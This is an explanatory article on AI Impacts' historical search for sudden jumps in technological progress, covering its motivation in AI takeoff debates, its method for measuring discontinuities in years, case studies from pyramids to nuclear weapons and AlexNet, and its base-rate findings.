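# AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in technological progress: origins, aims and findings

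## Why AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps, and who did the work

AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, that studies when and how advanced artificial intelligence might arrive. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014, and Grace leads its research. From 2015, alongside its work on AI, the group searched the records of ships, bridges, explosives, superconductors and other technologies for times when progress suddenly jumped far ahead of its earlier pace. The researchers wanted to know how often this happens, so that people debating whether AI will make such a jump could start from historical frequency rather than intuition.

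According to AI Impacts, the group grew out of its founders' experiment in ranking philanthropic causes through structured arguments and repeated discussion. They turned to AI risk when they saw how little anyone had researched or documented the subject, although many decisions, including their own, depended on it. The group is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015), MIRI described Christiano as a frequent collaborator and Grace as a part-time MIRI researcher. A donor had given MIRI money specifically to improve the young project's website.

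### The dispute over a leap

Grace (2015) set out two premises in *The AI Impacts Blog* when the group's blog opened on 9 January 2015. The first was that the details of AI's arrival matter, since seven years to prepare is very different from seventy, and a transition lasting a week from one lasting a decade. The second was that data and reasoning can improve people's guesses about those details. She then broke the question of how AI will arrive into successively smaller ones: whether AI will pass human level in a spurt or by increments, whether AI software often progresses in spurts, when any technology does so, and why explosives did so with nuclear weapons. The historical project starts with the last of these questions.

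*The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) listed the reasons some observers expected a leap. Software seems open to groundbreaking insights, and people can use a new algorithm without first building a factory. The ideas underlying intelligent behaviour may be simple enough for a researcher to find most of them at once. An AI that writes better AI might also speed up the work beyond what human programmers could manage, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

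Three years later, AI Impacts examined these and several other arguments in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can.) The group found none of them convincing, though it called the question open. It replied that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to take over, that society has invented many simple things before, and that although software is easy to copy, a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Much of this reply depends on the general claim that sudden jumps are rare in technology, and in 2018 the group had verified only about five of them. The historical search could test whether the claim was strong enough to support so much of the argument.

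The answer matters because a sudden jump could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead too great for anyone else to counter, or make a single deployment matter more than everything before it. AI Impacts thinks both outcomes arguably require a large jump in something, so the case for planning around them depends on how good the reasons are for expecting such a jump.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the debate over whether AGI will transform society is fundamentally a subjective, philosophical disagreement about the history and future of technological change. AI Impacts in effect agreed that the disagreement is about technological change, but was more hopeful that it need not be entirely subjective, because some of that history consists of dated measurements that researchers can collect.

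### What counts as a discontinuity

AI Impacts calls a sudden jump a *discontinuity*, meaning abrupt progress far above what the past trend predicted. Its researchers measure the size of a jump in years, by how much earlier the advance came than it would have at the old rate of progress. A jump of 10 to 100 years is a *moderate* discontinuity and one of at least 100 years is a *large* one; *substantial* covers both. Some records are so patchy that almost any new point will fall off the line drawn through the old ones, so the group calls a discontinuity *robust* only if a researcher judged it to be a clear departure from a well-formed trend.

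A *metric* is the quantity that researchers follow over time, such as the longest bridge span in the world. A *trend* is the historical record of one metric. One technology may have several metrics. For cotton gins, the machines that take the seeds out of cotton, the group thought of eight, including the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning and the number of injured workers. An *event* is the development behind a jump. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was one event that caused discontinuities in two trends, the speed of passengers across the Atlantic and the speed of military payloads. Grace preferred to count events because anyone can increase the number of jumps by defining more trends that are similar.

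A *base rate* is how often something happens in a group of comparable cases. It serves as a starting estimate for a new case when little else is known about it.

Progress can be very fast without being discontinuous in this sense. If AI improved itself in a loop, each step might be only a little quicker than the last, and AI Impacts accepted that this would not strictly be a discontinuity. It added that if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, people living through it would hardly notice the difference between this and a discontinuity.

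### Why Grace put this question first

In January 2015, Grace argued that forecasters need some view on how abrupt AI progress will be before deciding which other evidence deserves attention and how far to trust trends. To predict when AI will reach human level, someone might estimate how far the field still has to go and divide by how fast it is moving, or watch how quickly automation replaces workers or AI systems improve on tests. These methods all assume that the processes already under way will carry AI the whole distance. If the last stretch comes in one jump, the indicators may show nothing unusual until shortly before it happens, so they would be much less useful to a forecaster.

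Grace added an observation from what she called very preliminary research. AI researchers' answers about how fast their field was progressing implied that human-level AI would arrive much later than the dates they gave when asked directly. Perhaps they expected progress to speed up abnormally. She acknowledged that the gap could have many other explanations, and it is weak evidence.

Grace guessed that the question was tractable because so much bears on it, including the ordinary pattern of progress in other technologies, the known exceptions, and the theories that explain both. In the same post she announced a first list of cases, with a couple of very big jumps, a couple of smaller ones, a number of uncertain cases, and many rumoured ones that nobody had yet checked. Nuclear weapons came first, with something like 6,000 years of progress in one step. Grace illustrated this with tree stumps: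 a weight of explosive that could destroy one stump in the year 800 could destroy slightly more than three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. Next came high-temperature superconductors, a class of materials discovered in 1986 that carry electricity without resistance at temperatures physicists had thought too warm. She put that jump at roughly 150 years of progress.

The project acquired a formal statement of aims in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group revised over the following years. It gives two main questions:

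- How common are large discontinuities in metrics related to technological progress?
- Does anything predict where they will arise? For instance, do fields that depend on ideas jump more often, and does one jump in a trend make another more likely?

As a secondary question, the researchers asked what circumstances surrounded past sudden changes, since these might help predict the consequences of a sudden change in AI. They meant to use the frequency of past sudden changes as a baseline and then adjust it for whatever is particular to AI. The secondary question helps with that adjustment: if someone argues that AI will leap because intelligence rests on a simple insight, it is useful to know whether simple insights have produced leaps before.

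### Critical mass and the history of explosives

People already used nuclear weapons in arguments about AI when Grace put them first on her list, and she expected confusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had compared AI to a nuclear pile, a heap of fissile material such as uranium. Adding material does very little until the pile reaches critical mass. After that, the chain reaction runs much faster than the people who built the pile can act. Intelligence might behave the same way, with each improvement having a small effect until a system can improve itself.

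In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, published the day the blog opened, Grace (2015) pointed out that this analogy has nothing to do with the jump in the record of explosives. The analogy is about how a single pile behaves, while the jump was in the best explosive anyone had made by a given date. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 it was five million times as effective. Older explosives also worked by chain reaction, so that was not what set the new ones apart. The difference was that engineers had moved from chemical to nuclear energy, which is far stronger, and nature offers no source in between. Grace saw no obvious counterpart to that in AI.

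Grace considered whether the need for a critical mass explains why there were never any feeble nuclear weapons to fill the gap between chemical bombs and the first atomic ones. The dates rule out most of this explanation. Until scientists discovered fission in 1938, nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium was important, and the first detonation followed less than seven years later. Even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily stronger over that time, each year would still have brought around a thousand years of progress at the historical rate. In 2020 Grace again listed the threshold among features that could relate to the jump, along with the new physics, the huge investment and the late understanding that such a weapon was possible. Her 2015 arithmetic suggests that the threshold explains little of the jump. The history of explosives is evidence about something different, so it adds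 no support to the comparison with a nuclear pile.

### The public call for examples

In August 2015 the group offered money for cases it had missed. In *Introducing research bounties*, Grace (2015) presented the offer as an experiment in method and thanked John Salvatier for ongoing collaboration on it. AI Impacts (2015) offered $50 to $500 per good example, with about $500 for another example as good as nuclear weapons. Entrants had only to email a paragraph of the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B", with sources, probably including at least one series of measurements over time.

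AI Impacts preferred examples that were large, sharp, broad and rare. Ideally, the jump would be more than 20 times normal annual progress and would happen in less than a year. The group preferred broad categories, so the rapid spread of a whole kind of software was worth more than that of one version of one program. Because rarity counted, each new example would tend to earn less as the collection grew. The bar for size was fairly low, since 20 years' worth of progress within one year would count only as a moderate discontinuity. Even so, the group knew of just two good examples at the time, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and one moderate one. It promised to consider cases that broke its stated preferences but kept to their spirit.

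*Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, Hsu's article in *Discover* magazine, brought the call and its terms to some of the general public. AI Impacts closed the offer on 3 November 2016. A large backlog of entries built up, and in December 2019 the group had still not investigated them all. In April 2020 Grace apologised to the people who had earned bounties but not yet received them.

Besides the bounty, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* mentions suggestions from a question on Facebook, another on Quora, and personal contacts. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise and noted what the graphs were about, and they found other candidates while studying something else. They collected around ninety suggestions. Some were particular technologies, such as the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai, and others were whole trends,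 such as building heights. At the end of 2019, the researchers had not examined, or had not finished examining, about fifty candidates, and they had found no relevant data for many suggestions. Because everyone involved was looking for jumps, the pool was not a representative sample of technology.

For some years, Grace took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that sudden jumps were scarce. Suggested examples often turned out not to be discontinuous, and few were promising. In *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016), an interview published for the Future of Life Institute, she said that nuclear weapons were the only case her group had found of substantially more than 100 years of progress at once, and that a big jump "should not be the default expectation". By 2020 she had partly changed her mind. The researchers had received better suggestions and had come across many jumps where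 they were not particularly looking. She concluded that asking for examples had been a poor way to find them.

### Money, authors and dates

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave AI Impacts $49,310 in 2015. The grant came from a contest that distributed about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this grant and another $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. That researcher had to divide their time between the search for jumps and other work, including an estimate of the computing power of the human brain. By July 2022, AI Impacts as a whole had received over $700,000 from three funders, according to the EA Forum's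 *AI Impacts (Organisation)*.

The project's primary authors are Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. They credit Stephen Jordan, Jesko Zimmermann, Bren Worth, Finan Adamson and others with suggestions in response to the bounty. They single out Nuño Sempere among those who contributed later. AI Impacts had published a list of research projects that outsiders could take on, including finding and measuring discontinuities. Sempere did this in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, with detailed work on ship sizes and the time needed to travel around the world.

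AI Impacts put up its main project page on 2 February 2015, a few weeks after the first list of cases. Several people added cases over the next four years using somewhat different methods, and in 2019 the group went back over the collection to make the cases more consistent. AI Impacts (2020) lists thirteen new pages on individual cases among its work for 2020. The group last made substantial revisions to the main page on 12 April that year, and the next day Grace (2020) announced the results in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The main finding was that ten events had each clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once.

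AI Impacts has done little work on the project since. It last edited the main page on 8 March 2021, apparently to add a reference to Sempere's study, and its wiki copy still carried that date in November 2025. Most of the people who did the work no longer contribute to AI Impacts. In October 2023 it had four full-time staff, of whom only Korzekwa was a primary author of the project. Its website lists Korzekwa, Bergal, Kokotajlo, Salvatier and Christiano as past contributors, and Grace as its only researcher.

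## How the size of a jump was measured

In 2019 AI Impacts standardised a procedure for measuring the size of a jump in years. A researcher picks a metric, collects the successive records with their dates, and decides for each new record what trend the earlier ones formed, choosing a starting date and a shape, normally a straight line or an exponential curve. The researcher then calculates the average rate of progress from the start of that trend to the previous record, and works out how many years the advance to the new record would have taken at that rate. The size of the discontinuity is that number minus the years that actually passed between the two records.

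In symbols, suppose the trend starts at value y₀ in year t₀, the last record before the advance is y₁ in year t₁, and the advance reaches y₂ in year t₂. For a linear trend, the yearly rate r and the discontinuity D are:

r = (y₁ − y₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

D = (y₂ − y₁) / r − (t₂ − t₁)

An exponential trend grows by a constant percentage each year instead of a constant amount, so logarithms take the place of the values:

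g = (ln y₁ − ln y₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

D = (ln y₂ − ln y₁) / g − (t₂ − t₁)

Only ratios matter in the exponential version. Going from 1 to 2 counts for as much as going from 100 to 200.

### Three worked examples

AI Impacts illustrates the method with a made-up example. A metric has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new development now takes it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

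Between 1826 and 1929, the longest bridge span in the world grew from 176 metres to 564, or about 3.8 metres a year. The George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931, added another 503 metres, or about 134 years of growth at that rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* subtracts the two years since the previous record and puts the jump at 132 years.

For explosives, the metric is the relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. The trend starts with gunpowder in the year 800, at about 0.5. By 1942 the best explosive before the atomic bomb, hexanitrobenzene, had a factor of about 1.85, fewer than two doublings in over 1,100 years. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki in 1945, had a factor of about 4,500, more than eleven further doublings. In round numbers, eleven doublings at 550 years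 each take about 6,000 years, which matches Grace's 2015 estimate. More precise figures give about 605 years per doubling and 11.2 doublings, or roughly 6,800 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), which the group revised until 2020, rounds this to seven thousand.

A straight line through the same points would give a much larger figure. The factor rose by 1.35 in 1,142 years, or about 0.0012 a year, and at that pace a gain of nearly 4,500 would take about 3.8 million years. On a rising trend, a straight line always gives a larger jump than an exponential curve through the same two points, because the curve is above the line after the second point and reaches any higher value sooner. For the George Washington Bridge, an exponential trend would have cut the jump from 132 years to about 54, and from large to moderate.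 The bomb's jump is large by any reasonable method, and was still over three thousand years when AI Impacts dropped the early gunpowder point and fitted an exponential to the rest.

### Rules that shape the results

The researchers assumed that a trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, rather than searching for the curve that fitted best. They treated a trend as linear if it did not curve upwards. When in doubt, they leaned towards exponential, which is cautious because it makes the measured jumps smaller.

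The rate is an average between two end points, not a line of best fit, so the size of a jump depends heavily on where the trend starts. If the researchers had begun the bridge trend with the 137-metre span of the Chakzam Bridge of 1430, the George Washington Bridge would have been nearly 600 years ahead. They judged that progress since 1826 was a different trend. AI Impacts warns that such choices change the sizes of the jumps in this record, and even which bridges count as jumps. Still, five bridges, including the George Washington, stayed more than ten years ahead in every linear version the group tried.

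A point could count as a discontinuity only if there were at least two earlier points, since a single point has no slope. The researchers also ruled out points where they suspected earlier records were missing or where the value was too ambiguous. For each date, they entered the best figure they were confident of. If something measured between 10 and 12 in 1909, they entered 10. This could exaggerate the next advance, and they might add a note if 12 seemed likely and would change the result.

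When progress speeds up, the researchers generally start a new trend only at the third point, because it takes two jumps in a row to change their expectations. The second advance in a burst is therefore still compared with an average that includes the slow years, which can make it look enormous. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, was far taller than anything before it. The Meidum Pyramid followed within decades and also counted as a jump of more than a thousand years, although by then very tall pyramids were no longer a complete surprise.

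Splitting a record into shorter trends can also reveal jumps. Land speed records were never ten years ahead of a single straight line drawn from the first record. But AI Impacts found four discontinuities of 12 to 25 years when it treated the records as several successive straight lines. The record had been rising by only 1.8 miles per hour a year just before the first jet-propelled car, so the early jet cars stood out against the recent trend.

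The formula does not count catching up as a jump. If a metric that normally gains two units a year stands still for a century and then gains 200 units at once, the formula subtracts the 100 years that passed from the 100 years' worth of progress, giving zero. This excludes technologies that merely return to their old path after a war or a loss of interest. Stagnation can still affect the results, because a long flat stretch within the trend lowers the average rate and makes the next real advance look bigger.

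### The judgement of robustness

The formula produces a number even when the trend is poor, so the researchers finally judged whether each discontinuity was robust. Grace noted that the systematic method found many jumps that did not look remarkable to the eye and that the group had not necessarily noticed before.

Grace made these judgements herself and published them in a spreadsheet. She set no numerical threshold, but the more ambiguous the trend, the larger a jump had to be to pass. Fewer than a quarter of the discontinuities passed.

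A larger jump was not necessarily more robust. The Eiffel Tower of 1889 was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but that record had hardly moved since the pyramids, and Grace did not count the jump as robust. The height record for freestanding structures still standing at the time had been rising in the years just before. The tower was only 54 years ahead of that trend, but Grace counted this jump as robust.

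The person judging knew how each case turned out and which were famous, which is an obvious weakness. Grace thought more work might change one or two entries on the list of robust events, but would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The British steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 had roughly six times the volume of its nearest rival. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's largest battleships instead. The substitution is reasonable because the world record cannot have been growing much faster than the navy's. The world record can never be below the navy's, and three years earlier the largest ship in the world, the liner *Persia*, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warship.

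Naval tonnage had grown by about 0.43 per cent a year since 1637. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes more than four centuries. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of trend in tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead in displacement (the weight of the ship).

But the naval record fits another curve better, a kind of hyperbola:

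tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants, chosen so that one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line. That line reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives infinitely large ships. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead of this curve in tonnage, and 13 years ahead of a similar curve in displacement.

A ship built in 1858 could be at most 11 years ahead of this curve, because the curve predicted ships of any size, however large, by 1869. Ships did not keep growing along the hyperbola, and AI Impacts could not explain why they had followed it until then. This is a reason to distrust the smaller figure, though someone plotting the data in 1858 would not have known that the trend would end.

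The larger figure, 400 years, is how long the advance would have taken at the old rate of progress, which may not last. Other shipbuilders caught up with the Great Eastern in about forty years. The first longer ship appeared in 1899, and the first with a greater gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, in 1901.

### Nuclear weapons and the choice of metric

Almost any advance will look sudden on some metric, so AI Impacts excluded metrics on which a jump would be trivial: those nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and near copies of metrics already known to jump. This still left a choice of metrics, and that choice can matter a lot, as the case of explosives shows.

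The jump of seven thousand years is in energy per weight. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, compared energy per dollar and found hardly any change. An early atomic bomb cost about $25 million to make, and TNT with the same explosive power cost about $21 million. AI Impacts later estimated the cost per ton of TNT or its equivalent, in 2014 dollars, at $10,500 for TNT in 1920 and $16,800 for building one more bomb in 1946. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb, over the nine bombs made by then raises the 1946 figure to $111,000.

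These numbers are rough, and the comparison somewhat overstates the relative cost of the bomb, because the price of TNT covers only the explosive, while the price of an atomic bomb covers much more of the weapon. AI Impacts had no long series of prices, so it could not calculate a discontinuity in cost. It concluded only that nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosions cheaper.

Even cost can be measured in more than one way. Grace suspected that the cost of delivery might have changed more abruptly, because one atomic bomb needs one aircraft, while the same power in ordinary bombs needs a fleet and its crews. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the cost per death of nuclear weapons and of firebombing cities. By its estimates, the two were about equal during the war, even with the Manhattan Project included, and nuclear weapons were roughly ten times cheaper by 1950.

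Grace considered two reasons why cost might move more smoothly than energy per weight. The first is that people may take up a project as soon as it becomes worth the money, so it never suddenly becomes a bargain. This fits the prices but not the history, because a few years before the bomb most physicists did not think it possible, and nobody was waiting for it to become affordable. Grace found the second reason somewhat plausible. It is that people work hardest on the measures they care about, and so find the small improvements that make progress gradual. If so, forecasters would do better to track a metric close to what people want, though data on such metrics are usually the hardest to find.

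### Describing a trend and predicting it

A few days after the results came out, *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) set out a disagreement within the project about whether these numbers were meant to describe how progress went or to show how wrong a forecaster at the time would have been to trust the trend. When a clear trend leads up to a jump, the same calculation serves both purposes.

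Sometimes the trend before a jump becomes clear only with later data. When the first aeroplane crossed the Atlantic non-stop, it was unclear whether steamship speeds were rising linearly or exponentially. Later crossings by ship showed that the growth was linear, and on that basis Korzekwa suggested that ships would have needed 500 years to match the plane. A forecaster who had assumed exponential growth would have been wrong by far fewer years.

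Other information existed but was scattered or secret. Records for bridges, buildings and altitude came from different parts of the world, and probably nobody in 1945 knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear programmes. The project fits each trend only to the points that came before the advance, but it takes those points from lists compiled long afterwards, so the trend may include information that people at the time did not have.

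The formula puts the second transatlantic telegraph cable, of 1866, more than a thousand years ahead of the trend in the speed of a short message. But the first cable, eight years earlier, had worked extremely badly, and the second performed about as well as other good cables of its day. Anyone following the subject would have asked how soon someone would pay for another attempt and get a normal cable working, and extending the past trend would have done little to answer that.

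Korzekwa accepted that simulated forecasts would correct misleading results like this one, and that good answers about forecasting might ultimately be more valuable. The group chose a descriptive approach for the time being because other researchers could reuse the results and compare them across technologies. This approach also meant the group did not have to guess what a hypothetical forecaster would have believed about weapons just before the atomic bomb.

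## What the search found

The table lists the ten events that each caused at least one large robust discontinuity, with the sizes that AI Impacts calculated.

| Event | Date | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
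| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers, and of military payloads, across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
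| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

A jump equal to more years of earlier progress is not necessarily more important. The pyramid's figure is so high because the earlier trend was nearly flat. The tallest structures had taken about seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. Djoser's pyramid stood 62.5 metres high, and within about a century Egyptian builders had reached 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

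Two of the jumps, in nuclear weapons and superconductors, came from new science. Between 1911 and the mid-1980s, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose slowly from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to about 30. The first high-temperature superconductor, a ceramic discovered in 1986, was only 26 years ahead of trend, and Grace did not count that jump as robust. The big jump came a year later, when a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, was found to superconduct above 90 kelvin.

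Other jumps happened because someone wanted an extreme object. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* for a passenger trade with the Far East that never developed, and the ship lost money for years. The German army used the Paris Gun to bombard Paris from 75 miles away, with shells that rose about 25 miles. The gun was only accurate enough to hit a city, and was meant to frighten the inhabitants. Grace suggested that such a gun might have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, the altitude record is a poor guide to what engineers could do, because it partly reflects what armies wanted.

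The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a huge advance only for short messages. A ship took over a week to cross the Atlantic, while the cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. At that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

### Thresholds in range

Four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic, and Grace saw a reason such records might be prone to jumps. An aircraft's speed counts towards the transatlantic record only if the aircraft can cross the Atlantic. Aircraft can therefore become steadily faster for years without affecting the record, then raise it by all of that improvement at once when their range becomes long enough.

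The history of flight fits this account. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a substantial discontinuity. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aircraft were much faster by June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a converted bomber. AI Impacts gives the pair's average speed as 106 knots, about four times the liners' record.

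Aeroplanes did not suddenly become faster in 1919. The airspeed record, which does not depend on a plane's ability to cross an ocean, shows only one jump between 1903 and 1976 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, made that 19-year jump in 1956.

For missiles, the threshold in range is also a threshold in speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to be going fast enough to coast to its target. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at speed v travels furthest when it is fired at 45 degrees, and its range R and horizontal speed h are then:

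R = v² / g

h = v / √2

With gravitational acceleration of about 9.8 metres per second squared, a missile needs a launch speed of about 5,000 metres per second to travel 1,600 miles (about 2,600 kilometres), which gives it a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. The fastest earlier way to carry a weapon across the Atlantic was a Lockheed Constellation aircraft, which flew at 288 knots in 1945. The first ballistic missile to cover the distance was therefore bound to be far faster than the aircraft.

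That missile was the Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots, with considerable uncertainty. This uncertainty hardly affects the finding, because the jump would be below 100 years only if the missile's horizontal speed were less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

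Grace pointed out that the jump would not have happened if rockets had improved only as fast as planes, so that missiles crossed the ocean later or planes reached such speeds sooner. But rockets were improving faster, and she thought someone following both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump.

### Famous inventions that made no clear jump

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) reports no substantial discontinuity in American syphilis deaths or in reported cases, although penicillin is often credited with the steep fall in syphilis during the 1940s. The sharpest departure from the trend in deaths was a drop worth five years of progress in about 1940, two years before the United States had made enough penicillin to treat even ten people. The figures for reported cases begin only in 1941, so there is only a very short earlier trend to compare them with.

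Penicillin also seems to have been no more likely than the previous treatment to cure a patient who finished the course. That treatment, with arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90 per cent of those who completed it. But it took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to cure them. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could complete it. This greatly reduced what patients had to endure, though the researchers found no ready numbers for the improvement. They still doubted that it was a large discontinuity, because the arsenic drugs had replaced mercury only about thirty years earlier, and doctors had thought them an almost incredible advance.

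AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* puts Whitney's 1793 gin 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in cotton ginned per person per day. The jump is not robust, because the data are sparse and mostly second-hand or third-hand claims. Two more obscure gins, reported in 1747 and 1788, each appear to be over a thousand years ahead of trend, but the researchers may have missed the machines in between. American cotton production was already growing very fast before Whitney's gin and continued on much the same path afterwards, although the gin is supposed to have transformed the industry. Some growers still used the older foot-powered gins sixty years later.

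Sparse data made the printing press's effect on book production hard to interpret. The researchers had estimates for western Europe only every fifty or a hundred years. They measured a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate after the press appeared, but when data points are that far apart, some will be a century ahead of any fitted curve, and other periods had jumps nearly as big. Book prices also fell sharply, but they seem to have fallen about as much not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The change in growth rate was clearer, with book production doubling every 104 years before the press and every 43 years soon after it.

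### Image recognition and chess

Two of the trends concern AI, and neither has a substantial discontinuity. The better-known case is AlexNet, a neural network entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest, an annual competition to write programs that label images. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the images, while every previous team had mislabelled at least a quarter.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet's jump at three years of progress when measured by the raw error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. The last two measures make more sense, since cutting an error rate from 50 per cent to 49 is much easier than cutting it from 2 per cent to 1.

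This is weak evidence of smooth progress, because the contest had run only twice before. A ten-year jump in the raw error rate was also impossible. The best result had improved from 28.2 to 25.8 per cent in the previous year, and eleven years of progress at that rate would have taken the error below zero.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump equal to ten years of progress in the best chess program's rating between 1984 and 2018. The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware and rates them on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength from game results. The largest jump was four years, in 2008, and it stands out only because the rest of the trend is so regular. The jump was partly due to hardware, because the association introduced faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger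 program, Rybka 3.

### The counts

Grace gave the number of trends as 37 at the start of her April 2020 post and as 38 in its summary. The results page also gives 38, which fits the published percentages better. Twenty trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, published as 53 per cent of the total. That is correct for 38 trends, but for 37 it would be 54 per cent.

The project counted both discontinuities and the events that caused them:

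| | Discontinuities | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Large and robust | 14 | 10 |
| Moderate and robust | 6 | 5 |
| Not robust | 68 | 48 |
| Total | 88 | 63 |

Ten events produced fourteen large robust discontinuities because some broke several records. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three, in slightly different measures of the tallest structure. The *Great Eastern* accounts for two, in tonnage and displacement, and the transatlantic flight for another two.

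The five events in the second row are the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 (1956), metal pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa (2009). Each event appears only once, in the row for its clearest jump, so the Eiffel Tower is in the second row although it also caused larger jumps that were not robust.

### How common the jumps were

Large robust discontinuities occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent. This figure gives every trend equal weight, whether it covers a few decades or thousands of years.

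To calculate a yearly rate, the researchers divided the number of large robust discontinuities in each trend by the number of years it covered, then averaged the results across trends. The average was 0.1 per cent a year. Pooling the years from all the trends gives a much lower rate, about 0.02 per cent a year even when discontinuities of every kind are counted, because a few trends go back thousands of years with hardly any data.

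Large robust discontinuities accounted for an average of 14 per cent of a trend's total progress, although they made up only 1.4 per cent of new data points. Among trends with at least one such discontinuity, the average was 38 per cent.

The yearly rate can be tiny while the share of progress is not, because each jump is worth at least a hundred ordinary years. Suppose a metric rises by one unit a year for a thousand years and, once in that time, jumps by an extra 163 units. The yearly rate of jumps is 0.1 per cent, but the jump has supplied 163 of the 1,163 units gained, which is 14 per cent. More generally, if jumps occur at a rate of p per year and each is worth J years of steady progress, their share of the total is:

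share = pJ / (1 + pJ)

If a metric had a 0.1 per cent chance of a jump each year, even jumps of the minimum size, 100 years of progress at the previous rate, would supply 9 per cent of its progress. Jumps would be rare, but an explanation of how the metric reached its present level would have to include them.

The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so all these rates are probably too high for technology in general.

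Grace concluded that discontinuities, especially large ones, were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". In 2016 she had told Kumar that the main implication of the work was that "big jumps are fairly rare". Most of the technologies she had studied by then showed either no discontinuity or one of about 10 to 30 years, though she put the jump in superconductors at close to 100 years.

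Her new view reflected both the better examples found since 2016 and the many less obvious jumps that the systematic method had detected. She was unsure how much the less obvious jumps matter. Most of them are among the 68 discontinuities that are not robust, so they do little to explain why the number of clear jumps worth well over a century of progress grew from one to ten.

### Where the jumps occurred

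The researchers sorted the metrics by what they measure. A *product feature* is a desirable quality of a usable product that is not the main point of making it, such as the size of a ship. The 16 product features had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 metrics. They had an average of 2 large discontinuities each, compared with 0.3 for the others. The six metrics that came close to a product's main purpose, such as the cotton ginned per person per day, had no large discontinuities in the group's table.

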